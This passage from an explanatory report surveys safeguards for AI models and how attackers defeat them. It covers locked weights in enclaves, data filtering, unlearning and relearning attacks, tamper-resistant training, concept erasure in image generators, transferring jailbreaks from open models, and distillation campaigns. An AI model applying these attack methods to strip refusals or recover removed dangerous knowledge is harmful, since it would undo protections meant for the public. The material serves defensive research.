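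A valid signature shows only that the file matches what the publisher signed. The publisher may have trained the model badly or put in a backdoor. F5 Labs points out that most developers of open models don't disclose their training data, so an outsider has little to check. A host may also fine-tune the model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, which creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that these changes can weaken built-in protections even when the model performs its tasks as well as before. After checking the original file, the host therefore needs to test the version it will serve.

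### Locked copies on protected hardware

A locked local copy of a model is meant for cases where customers want to keep their data on their own machines and the developer wants to keep the weights secret. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage, but the computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and a user who controls the computer could copy them then.

Protected hardware is one way to let people run a model on their own computers while keeping its weights secret. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) uses an enclave, a part of a processor whose memory other programs can't read, even programs the computer's owner controls. The enclave first proves to the provider that it is running the approved program. The provider then sends encrypted weights that only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave runs the model on the user's data and returns an answer, without revealing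 the data to the provider or the weights to the user.

Hanzlik and colleagues ran small image-recognition networks on a prototype that used Intel's SGX enclaves, which at the time gave a program about 90 megabytes of protected memory. A text model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes, more than 150 times the enclave's protected memory. Other researchers had also just found an attack that broke that whole generation of SGX. Hanzlik and colleagues told readers not to use it in practice and presented their design as suitable for safer future hardware.

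Servers now have much larger protected environments, some of which include graphics chips. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE published in September 2026. The developer encrypts the weights and specifies where they may run. When the customer's server starts the model, it asks a separate service, the key broker, for a single-use random challenge. The server's processor (and its graphics chip, if the developer requires it) then signs a report that contains the challenge and a measurement of the running software. The broker checks the report and releases the decryption key only if everything matches. Because each challenge is new, the customer can't get a key by replaying an old report.

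Unlike with a free download, the developer can later withdraw access, for example to replace a faulty version. But a server that has already decrypted the weights could presumably keep using them until the software stops it or needs the key again.

OPAQUE says that it tested the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 checks test the logic of the standard, not the security of any hardware, so a developer has to test the actual machine separately. The broker can't distinguish a signature made by a genuine chip from one made by someone who extracted that chip's signing key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and a customer who keeps the server in its own building has plenty of opportunity to try one.

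Phones have protected hardware, mainly for encryption keys and fingerprint or face data. An app can encrypt its model and keep the key in that hardware. But if the phone runs the model in ordinary memory, someone who takes control of the operating system may be able to copy the decrypted weights.

### Partial and transformed weights

A developer can also let users download most of a model's layers but run the remaining few on its own server, so that the downloaded part is useless alone. The developer could then count and refuse requests, but the user would need a connection to the server for every answer. Cryptographic methods can run a model while the data and weights stay encrypted, but they are orders of magnitude slower than running it normally.

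Another approach is to release a transformed version of the weights that gives the same answers but supposedly doesn't reveal the originals. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, argue that such schemes have relied on informal claims of security, so they define precisely what an attacker must be unable to do. Under their definitions, a scheme is correct if the released weights give the same outputs as the originals, within a small tolerance.

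In a weight recovery attack, the attacker receives W′ and tries to reconstruct the original weights, W. The scheme is secure against this attack if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of getting close enough to W. Yang and colleagues consider this a weak requirement, because an attacker may be able to do damage without the exact original weights. Failing it still shows that a scheme is broken. TaylorMLP, the scheme they tested, did not keep its weights secret.

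**Efficient inference.** Some schemes deliberately make the released model slow, so that people can try it but can't use it on a large scale. TaylorMLP is meant to slow the model by up to eight times. Here the attacker receives W′ and an input, and wins by producing the same output with less computation than the slow model needs. Compressing W′ might be enough, and the attacker doesn't have to recover W.

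This definition limits the attacker's computation for a single input, so it doesn't cover someone who does a lot of computation once to reduce the computation for every later answer. Suppose the slow model uses eight units of computation per answer, and the attacker can use a million units to train a substitute that needs only one unit per answer. After about 143,000 answers (1,000,000 ÷ 7), the attacker will have used less computation in total than with the slow model. That is too many answers for a hobbyist but not for a company that wants to resell the model.

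**Weight leakage.** The developer trains two models on the same data and gets different weights, W₀ and W₁. It picks one at random and releases the transformed version. The attacker sees both originals and the released version, and guesses which original the developer used. Yang and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as

2 × |probability of a correct guess − ½|.

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A scheme that leaks nothing about the model's weights should keep the advantage close to 0. An attacker who could recover the original weights could compare them with W₀ and W₁ and win, so a scheme that passes this test also prevents weight recovery.

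The test may be too strict for any usable model, though. An attacker could give the same prompt to all three models and see which original gives the same answer as the released one. This would work even if the released model leaked nothing about the weights beyond what its answers reveal. The definition limits the attacker's computation, but the limit would have to be low enough to rule out this comparison.

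Yang and colleagues recommend that designers state their security goals, prove that the scheme meets them under explicit assumptions, and then have people attack it. The attacks matter because a proof may leave out some feature of the real system, and a broken scheme is hard to replace once copies are in circulation.

### Secret weights and harmful answers

All three definitions concern the weights or the cost of running them, not the model's outputs. A correct scheme has to produce the same outputs as the original model, so a jailbreak that works on the original should also work on the locked copy. In the earlier notation, a perfect lock does not lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

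For models run on protected hardware, Hanzlik and colleagues define "ML model secrecy" to mean that any attack that works on the local copy must also work through a hosted API. This prevents the user from learning more than the API would reveal, but it still allows every attack that needs only inputs and outputs. A local copy that never reports back also lacks the logs and bans that help protect a hosted service, and the definition doesn't account for this.

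A lock still prevents the user from fine-tuning the refusals away, and it can keep a filter in place. If the developer puts an output filter inside the enclave with the model, the user can't delete it as they could with an ordinary download, because the changed program would fail the hardware check and get no key. Hanzlik and colleagues built defences into MLCapsule in this way, but these protected the model and its training data rather than blocking harmful answers.

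The enclave could also count requests and stop after a daily limit. But SGX stores the enclave's saved state on the user's disk. The user can't read or edit it, but could reset the count by restoring a copy saved earlier in the day. Hanzlik and colleagues point to hardware counters that only go up as one solution. The limit would apply to each machine separately, so an attacker with ten machines would get ten times as many attempts unless the developer also restricted the number of keys.

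If someone extracts the weights and shares them, the developer can refuse to issue new keys, but a decrypted copy runs without a key and has only the safeguards built into the model.

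## Building safeguards into weights before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to finish its safeguards first, because it can't add any to copies that people have already downloaded. Before training, it can remove dangerous material from the data. After pretraining, it can teach the model to refuse harmful requests, try to make it forget dangerous knowledge, or train it to withstand later tampering. Developers of image generators can also try to erase a particular subject or style from the model.

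Filtering the training data comes first and is the hardest safeguard to redo. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice an ineffective filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep text models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on that material.

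The filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searches every training document for key terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The program keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checks whether the remaining documents concern the sensitive subject, since a harmless article about food hygiene might mention pathogens several times. The word search takes little computing power, and because it deals with most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

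The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens in a main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with more specialised and instructional material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. Another model had the same strict filter in the main phase, but in the final phase they used the classifier to keep harmless documents, so only 5.0% of that phase's documents were removed.

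O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, when guessing at random should score 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and on this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no overall loss of ability outside biology.

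The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning lasting 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of the biology text they had missed. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the best safeguards added after pretraining. This matters to a business that wants to adapt an open model without accidentally making it dangerous.

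An attacker with money can easily afford 10,000 steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $140 if renting one chip costs $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect the training material to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. Suppose an attacker could assemble something suitable for $50,000. Shared among the 10,000 downloaders in the earlier example, that would be $5 each, and the attacker could reuse the material on the next open model. Filtering therefore protects best where suitable material is scarce and takes an expert to recognise.

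The experiment has other limits. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers tested the models' factual knowledge, not their ability to give practical help with a weapon. They say that different attacks would probably have recovered more.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it is given, so a user can paste in a scientific paper and ask about it, or connect the model to a search engine.

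O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract. The researchers then added circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, and the models became much worse at using the abstract. But when they both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

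How much this weakness matters depends on the user. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search engine offers limited extra help, since a person could use the search engine directly. This argument is more convincing when the person needs a simple fact than when they need a technical paper they can't follow without help.

For a hosted model, the same weakness can be useful. The provider could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and put it in a separate database that only vetted researchers can use. The researchers' version of the model would then have access to information that the public version lacks, without any retraining.

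### Where filtering works less well

The filter for gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter, but developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a filter failed because it was bad or because the subject is hard to filter.

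Some subjects seem harder to filter. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can work for whole fields but has failed for some narrow scientific topics. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

Filtering toxic language out of training data has produced models that were less robust to some jailbreaks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this is because toxicity is a tendency, while the biology they removed consists of precise facts. A model can compose an insult from ordinary words, but it can't work out the details of a laboratory procedure from general text. It may also need training on insults to recognise and decline a request for one. This explanation fits the results so far.

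Developers of biological models, which work with genetic or protein sequences, have relied heavily on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins. This safeguard's resistance to tampering was untested before the paper's own experiments, according to the paper, so the results for text models may not carry over.

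### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In the most effective version, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder, and the model never learned to predict them.

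One study filtered medical content out of training data, either token by token or by whole document. With token filtering, its largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

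The factor of 7,000 describes how little medical knowledge the model had at release, not how much more computing power an attacker would need to teach it medicine. In Rathi and Radford's attacks, fine-tuning needed roughly nine times as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a factor of only about two in a model with one billion weights. A model with almost no knowledge of a subject may still learn it quickly because it has already learned the language and the neighbouring sciences.

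### Refusal and unlearning

After pretraining, the developer usually trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This is useful even if the pretraining data was filtered, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may answer anyway. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model trained on data with medical content removed could learn to refuse medical questions and still answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to tell familiar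 words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to decide when to refuse. It was poor at telling one medical speciality from another, so a developer couldn't easily train it to refuse questions about infectious diseases but answer those about neurology.

If a model has already learned something dangerous, the developer can try unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three possible results:

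- **Suppressed behaviour:** the model stops giving the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may still be in its weights.
- **Weakened representations:** the traces inside the model are fainter, but an attacker may recover some of the knowledge.
- **True forgetting:** the knowledge is gone, even for someone who has the weights.

The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the first level and calls true forgetting an open challenge. An attacker sometimes doesn't need the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which unlearned models revealed supposedly forgotten information when someone rephrased a question or translated it into another language.

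A widely used method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) shows how a model can appear to forget. RMU works on the model's activations. Let h be the activations of the model in training, h₀ those of the original model, and u a random direction. In simplified form, RMU minimises

‖h(dangerous text) − cu‖² + α‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²,

where c sets how large the random activations should be and α sets how much harmless text counts. The first term makes the model process dangerous text as if it were noise. The second keeps its processing of harmless text the same. Neither term directly measures whether the facts are still stored somewhere in the weights.

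### What relearning speed reveals

A relearning test can show whether unlearned information is still in a model's weights. Suppose a developer tries to remove 200 unrelated facts from a model. A tester fine-tunes it on 100 of them, then asks about the other 100. If the model can now answer, the information must still have been in its weights, because the first 100 facts don't reveal the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation of this kind by Deeb and Roger, in which leading unlearning methods allowed recovery rates above 88%.

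The same paper's explanation is that most methods alter the largest patterns in a model's activations, and a little fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Its own method also alters smaller patterns, which mostly stayed altered after fine-tuning. On a test of hacking knowledge, a model unlearned this way and then attacked scored markedly lower than models unlearned in other ways. The method makes relearning harder, but the results don't show that the knowledge has been removed.

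Glarou and Jaggi also tested how fast models relearn a whole subject. They fine-tuned four models, each with about one billion weights, on articles about medicine, which was again the unwanted subject. They stopped when each model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The middle column shows the damage before this fine-tuning attack, measured as the rise in the model's loss on medical questions. This loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answers.

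| Method | Rise in loss on medical questions | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2,090,000 |

RMU degraded the model's medical answers the most, but the attack needed only 50% more text after RMU than after filtering alone. Anyone who tested the models only before the attack would have ranked RMU first. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern. Their RMU model improved almost immediately during fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually.

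The method in the last row, which Glarou and Jaggi call DETER, moves unlearning into pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step on some of the medical documents that the filter removed, but in the direction that makes the model worse at predicting them:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ; medical text).

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the prediction loss, ∇L for the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. The next 50 steps restore much of the performance lost on other subjects. In this experiment, the model's general predictions were about as good as the unfiltered model's, but it did slightly worse on biology questions than the model with filtering alone.

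Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* isn't a comparable figure, because O'Brien and colleagues tested larger models and measured answers to questions instead of predictions of articles. The advantage over token filtering also faded when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens. By then, the two models did about equally well on medical questions.

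The effect of model size is more encouraging for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi increased model size from about 0.1 billion to one billion weights, the fine-tuning needed to undo suppression rose from 390,000 to 2.09 million tokens, while the amount needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 to 100,000. If the trend for suppression continued, the method would suit large models well, but the leading open models are hundreds of times larger than any in this experiment.

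### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training is designed to make a model harder to retrain, which filtering does only as a side effect. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the original weights so that the attack works less well.

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has two levels. At the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from the current weights, θ, and fine-tunes them for K steps:

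θ₀ = θ, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇H(θₖ).

H is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to give harmful answers. Call the final weights attack(θ). At the outer level, the defender chooses θ to minimise

average over simulated attacks of D(attack(θ)) + λR(θ).

D is high if the attacked model prefers a harmful answer to a refusal. R is high if the released model has lost ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much R counts. The developer judges the weights by how the model behaves after someone has tampered with them. This takes a lot of computation, because the developer must run at least one attack before each adjustment.

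The average covers only the attacks the defender has thought to simulate, but a real attacker can choose any attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained models with TAR using simulated attacks of between 4 and 16 steps. Someone who downloads the model can run thousands of steps. They can also use different data or adjust the weights more gently, and the defender's training gives no guarantee about the result. Even among the simulated attacks, an average can hide a failure. If 99 out of 100 attacks fail completely, the average looks excellent, but an attacker can use the one that works.

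According to O'Brien and colleagues, outside tests by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also made models less fluent and harmed abilities it was supposed to preserve. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because they considered it resource-intensive and delicate.

A newer method, SEAM, tries to make an attack ruin the model. Suppose that g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the ordinary loss changes by approximately

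−η(g · b).

SEAM trains the model so that the gradient of the loss on harmful data points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the ordinary loss. Fine-tuning on harmful data then raises the ordinary loss, so the attacker gets a model that is more willing to help with harmful requests but less capable overall. This relies on a first-order approximation that holds only for small steps from the released weights. After a larger change, the gradients may no longer oppose each other.

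The 2026 results suggest that both methods defend against too narrow a threat. Kuo and colleagues found that simple, well-known attacks that involved no fine-tuning raised protected models' rate of harmful answers to between 16% and 96%, from a starting rate that was usually below 10%. TAR held up better than SEAM. On one set of requests, harmful answers from a model with eight billion weights rose from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM. Both methods had trained the models to keep refusing without removing the harmful knowledge, so an attacker only had to get around the refusal.

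Kuo and colleagues then added one of these attacks to the training, which lowered the success rates of the attacks they tried by 10% to 20%. This helps, but the developer still has to anticipate each kind of attack. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and also found defences of this type largely unsuccessful.

Tamper-resistant training may still be worth adding to a model trained on filtered data. The simulated attacker would then have to teach the model something new, which should take longer than restoring suppressed knowledge. But none of these results justifies relying on tamper-resistant training alone when releasing a dangerous model.

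### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Developers of image generators tried data filtering early. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used an automated classifier to remove adult pictures from the training data. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and version 2.1, released the following month, used a less strict filter. Retraining a generator every time its developer wants to remove something else is also very expensive. Concept erasure, in which the developer edits a finished model, is cheaper.

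Many erasure methods take advantage of the way a prompt guides the picture. At each step, the denoiser estimates the noise in the unfinished picture z twice, once with the encoded prompt c and once without a prompt (∅). Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the combined estimate as

Φ(z, ∅) + α[Φ(z, c) − Φ(z, ∅)].

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes, and a value of α above 1 exaggerates it. To erase Van Gogh's style, a developer can fine-tune the denoiser so that its estimate for "Van Gogh" matches the original model's estimate for a harmless substitute, such as "artist":

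minimise ‖Φ_new(z, "Van Gogh") − Φ_original(z, "artist")‖².

Some methods instead calculate the altered weights directly, which is faster. Either way, a prompt for a Van Gogh then produces an ordinary painting. But the change affects only what the words "Van Gogh" produce, and the model may still be able to paint in his style if something else triggers it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call this "guidance-based avoidance". They contrast it with "destruction-based removal", which makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. One such method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. Another, called a task vector, first trains a copy to draw the concept more often and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

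θ_erased = θ − λ(θ_copy − θ).

To test whether erasure destroys a model's knowledge of a concept or only steers the model away from it, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to bring them back. In one test, an automated search used the model's weights to find an input that made it produce the concept again. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model ran the rest. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the same measure for concepts that the developer wanted to keep.

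| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by search | Unfinished picture | Concepts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (calculates new weights directly) | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x (fine-tunes the layers that read the prompt) | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes the denoiser) | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO (trains against inputs found by search) | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
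| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all six methods seem to work. The other tests show that UCE and ESD-x mostly left the ability to draw the concept in place. Gradient ascent came closest to destroying it, but also made the model much worse at drawing other things. STEREO resisted the search because its developers had trained it against such inputs, yet it often completed the unfinished pictures. TAR has the same problem with unfamiliar attacks.

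Some tests in the study are less informative than others. When Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture and asked the erased models to fill it in, the classifier recognised the concept at least 61% of the time for every method. But the classifier was given the whole picture, so it could have recognised the concept from the part that was never hidden. Even gradient ascent had failures that don't show up in the averages. Extra random noise during generation sometimes revived a concept when the search for an input had failed.

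### More robust erasure

Recent methods try to find and block inputs that still produce an erased concept. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage process that many of them share. The developer searches for an encoded input that makes the model produce the concept again, then changes the weights so that this input no longer works. The developer repeats both stages with the altered model.

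A thorough search is slow because the developer has to average over many random noise patterns. Yin and colleagues compared a search using 100 samples with one using a single sample. The quick search found inputs that revived the concept less faithfully, so a developer who trained against them would leave more of the concept in the model. The researchers' method, S-GRACE, also uses one sample but keeps the input close in meaning to the erased concept. This closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two searches, on a score that compares pictures with the concept. S-GRACE takes about four minutes to erase a concept.

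S-GRACE changes only the text encoder. Kim and Qi consider this approach convenient because a developer can put the edited encoder into other generators that use the same type of encoder. For an open model, it is also a weakness, because a user could presumably recover the erased concept by putting the original encoder back, since the denoiser is unchanged. An erasure method for downloadable weights should therefore change the denoiser, which generates the image.

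Other methods define the concept more broadly. Erasing the keyword "nudity" may miss descriptions that never use the word. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erases a concept through many descriptions, and reports better resistance to three kinds of recovery attack than keyword-based methods. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that a robust method must stop the model from drawing the concept at all, because some attacks use no text.

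Switching off parts of the denoiser is another option. *Concept Acupuncturist* compared several methods for preventing nudity and found that ConceptPrune, which sets the neurons associated with a concept to zero, was the hardest to bypass with adversarial prompts. ESD and UCE did worse, as they had in Lu and colleagues' tests. The paper's own method, ConceptACP, came second on average but did less damage to unrelated concepts.

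All these tests concern attackers who change the input, so they provide little evidence about someone who downloads the model and retrains it. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) used retraining to restore erased concepts in both Stable Diffusion and FLUX, a newer family with a different architecture, without collecting any pictures of those concepts. Kim and Qi list one method, IMMA, that prepares a generator's weights to resist unwanted fine-tuning, much as TAR does for text models. Most erasure methods don't attempt this.

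Scarce training material is less of an obstacle to generating nude images than to weapons research. An attacker can easily find suitable pictures, needs no scientific training to choose them, and can use the same fine-tuning tools as hobbyists. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

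## How open models and stolen weights weaken hosted safeguards

Other developers' open models can weaken a provider's safeguards even if the provider keeps its own weights secret. Someone who can't get an answer from a hosted model can practise attacks on an open model, or use the hosted model's harmless answers to improve the open one. A thief who copies the secret weights avoids the hosted safeguards altogether. A developer that tests its own service in isolation will miss these risks.

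### Practising on an open model

Models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works on one sometimes works on another. Researchers call this transfer. It lets an attacker do most of the searching offline, with full feedback and no risk of a ban, and send only the most promising inputs to the hosted service.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), researchers used open models to search for text that would make a model comply with harmful requests. Some of the text they found also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they didn't have. The attacker in *SneakyPrompt* can also use an open model to help attack a hosted image generator.

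Testing inputs on an open model first can make it much cheaper to attack a hosted one. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success and a 20% chance of a ban per attempt needed 201 accounts on average, at a cost of $10,050. If the attacker sends only inputs that worked on an open model, and one in 20 of them also works on the hosted model, the average falls to five accounts, or $250, at the same ban rate. If the provider then adds a filter that the attacker couldn't practise on, and it blocks 95% of the inputs that would have worked, the average rises to 81 accounts, or $4,050, even if the filter doesn't lead to any more bans.

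Tests of current filtered services haven't isolated the effect of transferring attacks from open models, but they suggest that transfer alone is rarely enough to defeat the best of these services. People who attacked Anthropic's newest classifiers could have practised on any open model, but they found only one high-risk vulnerability. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the hosted service, which would have been unnecessary if inputs developed on an open model had worked reliably. This evidence is indirect and has little bearing on services with weaker filters.

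The provider's best defence is a filter that attackers can neither download nor imitate. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that first train a local model to mimic a closed system and then look for weaknesses in the imitation. Training a good imitation usually takes many queries, so the provider has a chance to notice.

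### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a rival can also distill a company's model by collecting answers from its hosted service.

The teacher's filters are separate programs, so the student doesn't acquire them. It could learn to refuse if its training data contained enough refusals, but a rival who wants useful answers has little reason to ask forbidden questions or keep the refusals. If the rival then publishes the student's weights, abilities that were available only behind a provider's safeguards become available without them.

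Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. The February figures in this table come from Anthropic. The Alibaba figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the other summer figures come from Infobae's article about that report, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
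|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Disclosed in February |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Disclosed in February |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Disclosed in February |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

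Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June 10 letter to two US senators. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice.

The number of requests per account varied widely. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account each day. A provider that looked for unusually busy accounts would catch the Alibaba campaign but miss Moonshot's. The content of Moonshot's requests wouldn't have looked strange either, because, according to Anthropic, Moonshot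 was secretly forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and showing them the answers.

### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. Outsiders can't check its logs, and it has a commercial interest in the matter. It also supports restricting chip exports to China, and argues that these campaigns strengthen the case for doing so.

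*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, makes similar accusations. It names six companies, five of which Anthropic also named, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But the advisory contains at least one error. It says DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

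Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It hadn't responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June either, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian isn't a neutral observer, because he used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

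Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people also accuse American developers of training on others' data without permission, and music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. These complaints are relevant to whether distillation is unfair, which is a separate question from whether it weakens safeguards.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure what the student model learned. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. GLM-5.2, which comes from one of the accused companies, refused none of SaferAI's hazardous tasks. That is consistent with Anthropic's account, but a developer can also leave refusal training out of a model it built entirely by itself.

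### Making distillation harder

Bans alone have mostly moved the traffic to other accounts. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the requests quickly shifted to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the companies used the same resellers. Providers therefore have reason to share information about distillation attempts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to do so, according to Music Business Worldwide.

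A provider can also make its answers less useful for training. A model's reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, so Anthropic withholds the raw version from customers, although some distillers found ways to extract it. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could harm an honest customer whom the provider suspects by mistake, because the customer may rely on a worsened answer without noticing, whereas after a refusal they could complain or go elsewhere.

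Strong safeguards may also lead distillers to copy other models instead. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, but found its defences too hard to breach and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But the US agencies say Moonshot obtained a significant amount of data from Fable 5. A provider may not be able to trace all such data, because resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them.

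### Harmless answers that strengthen an open model

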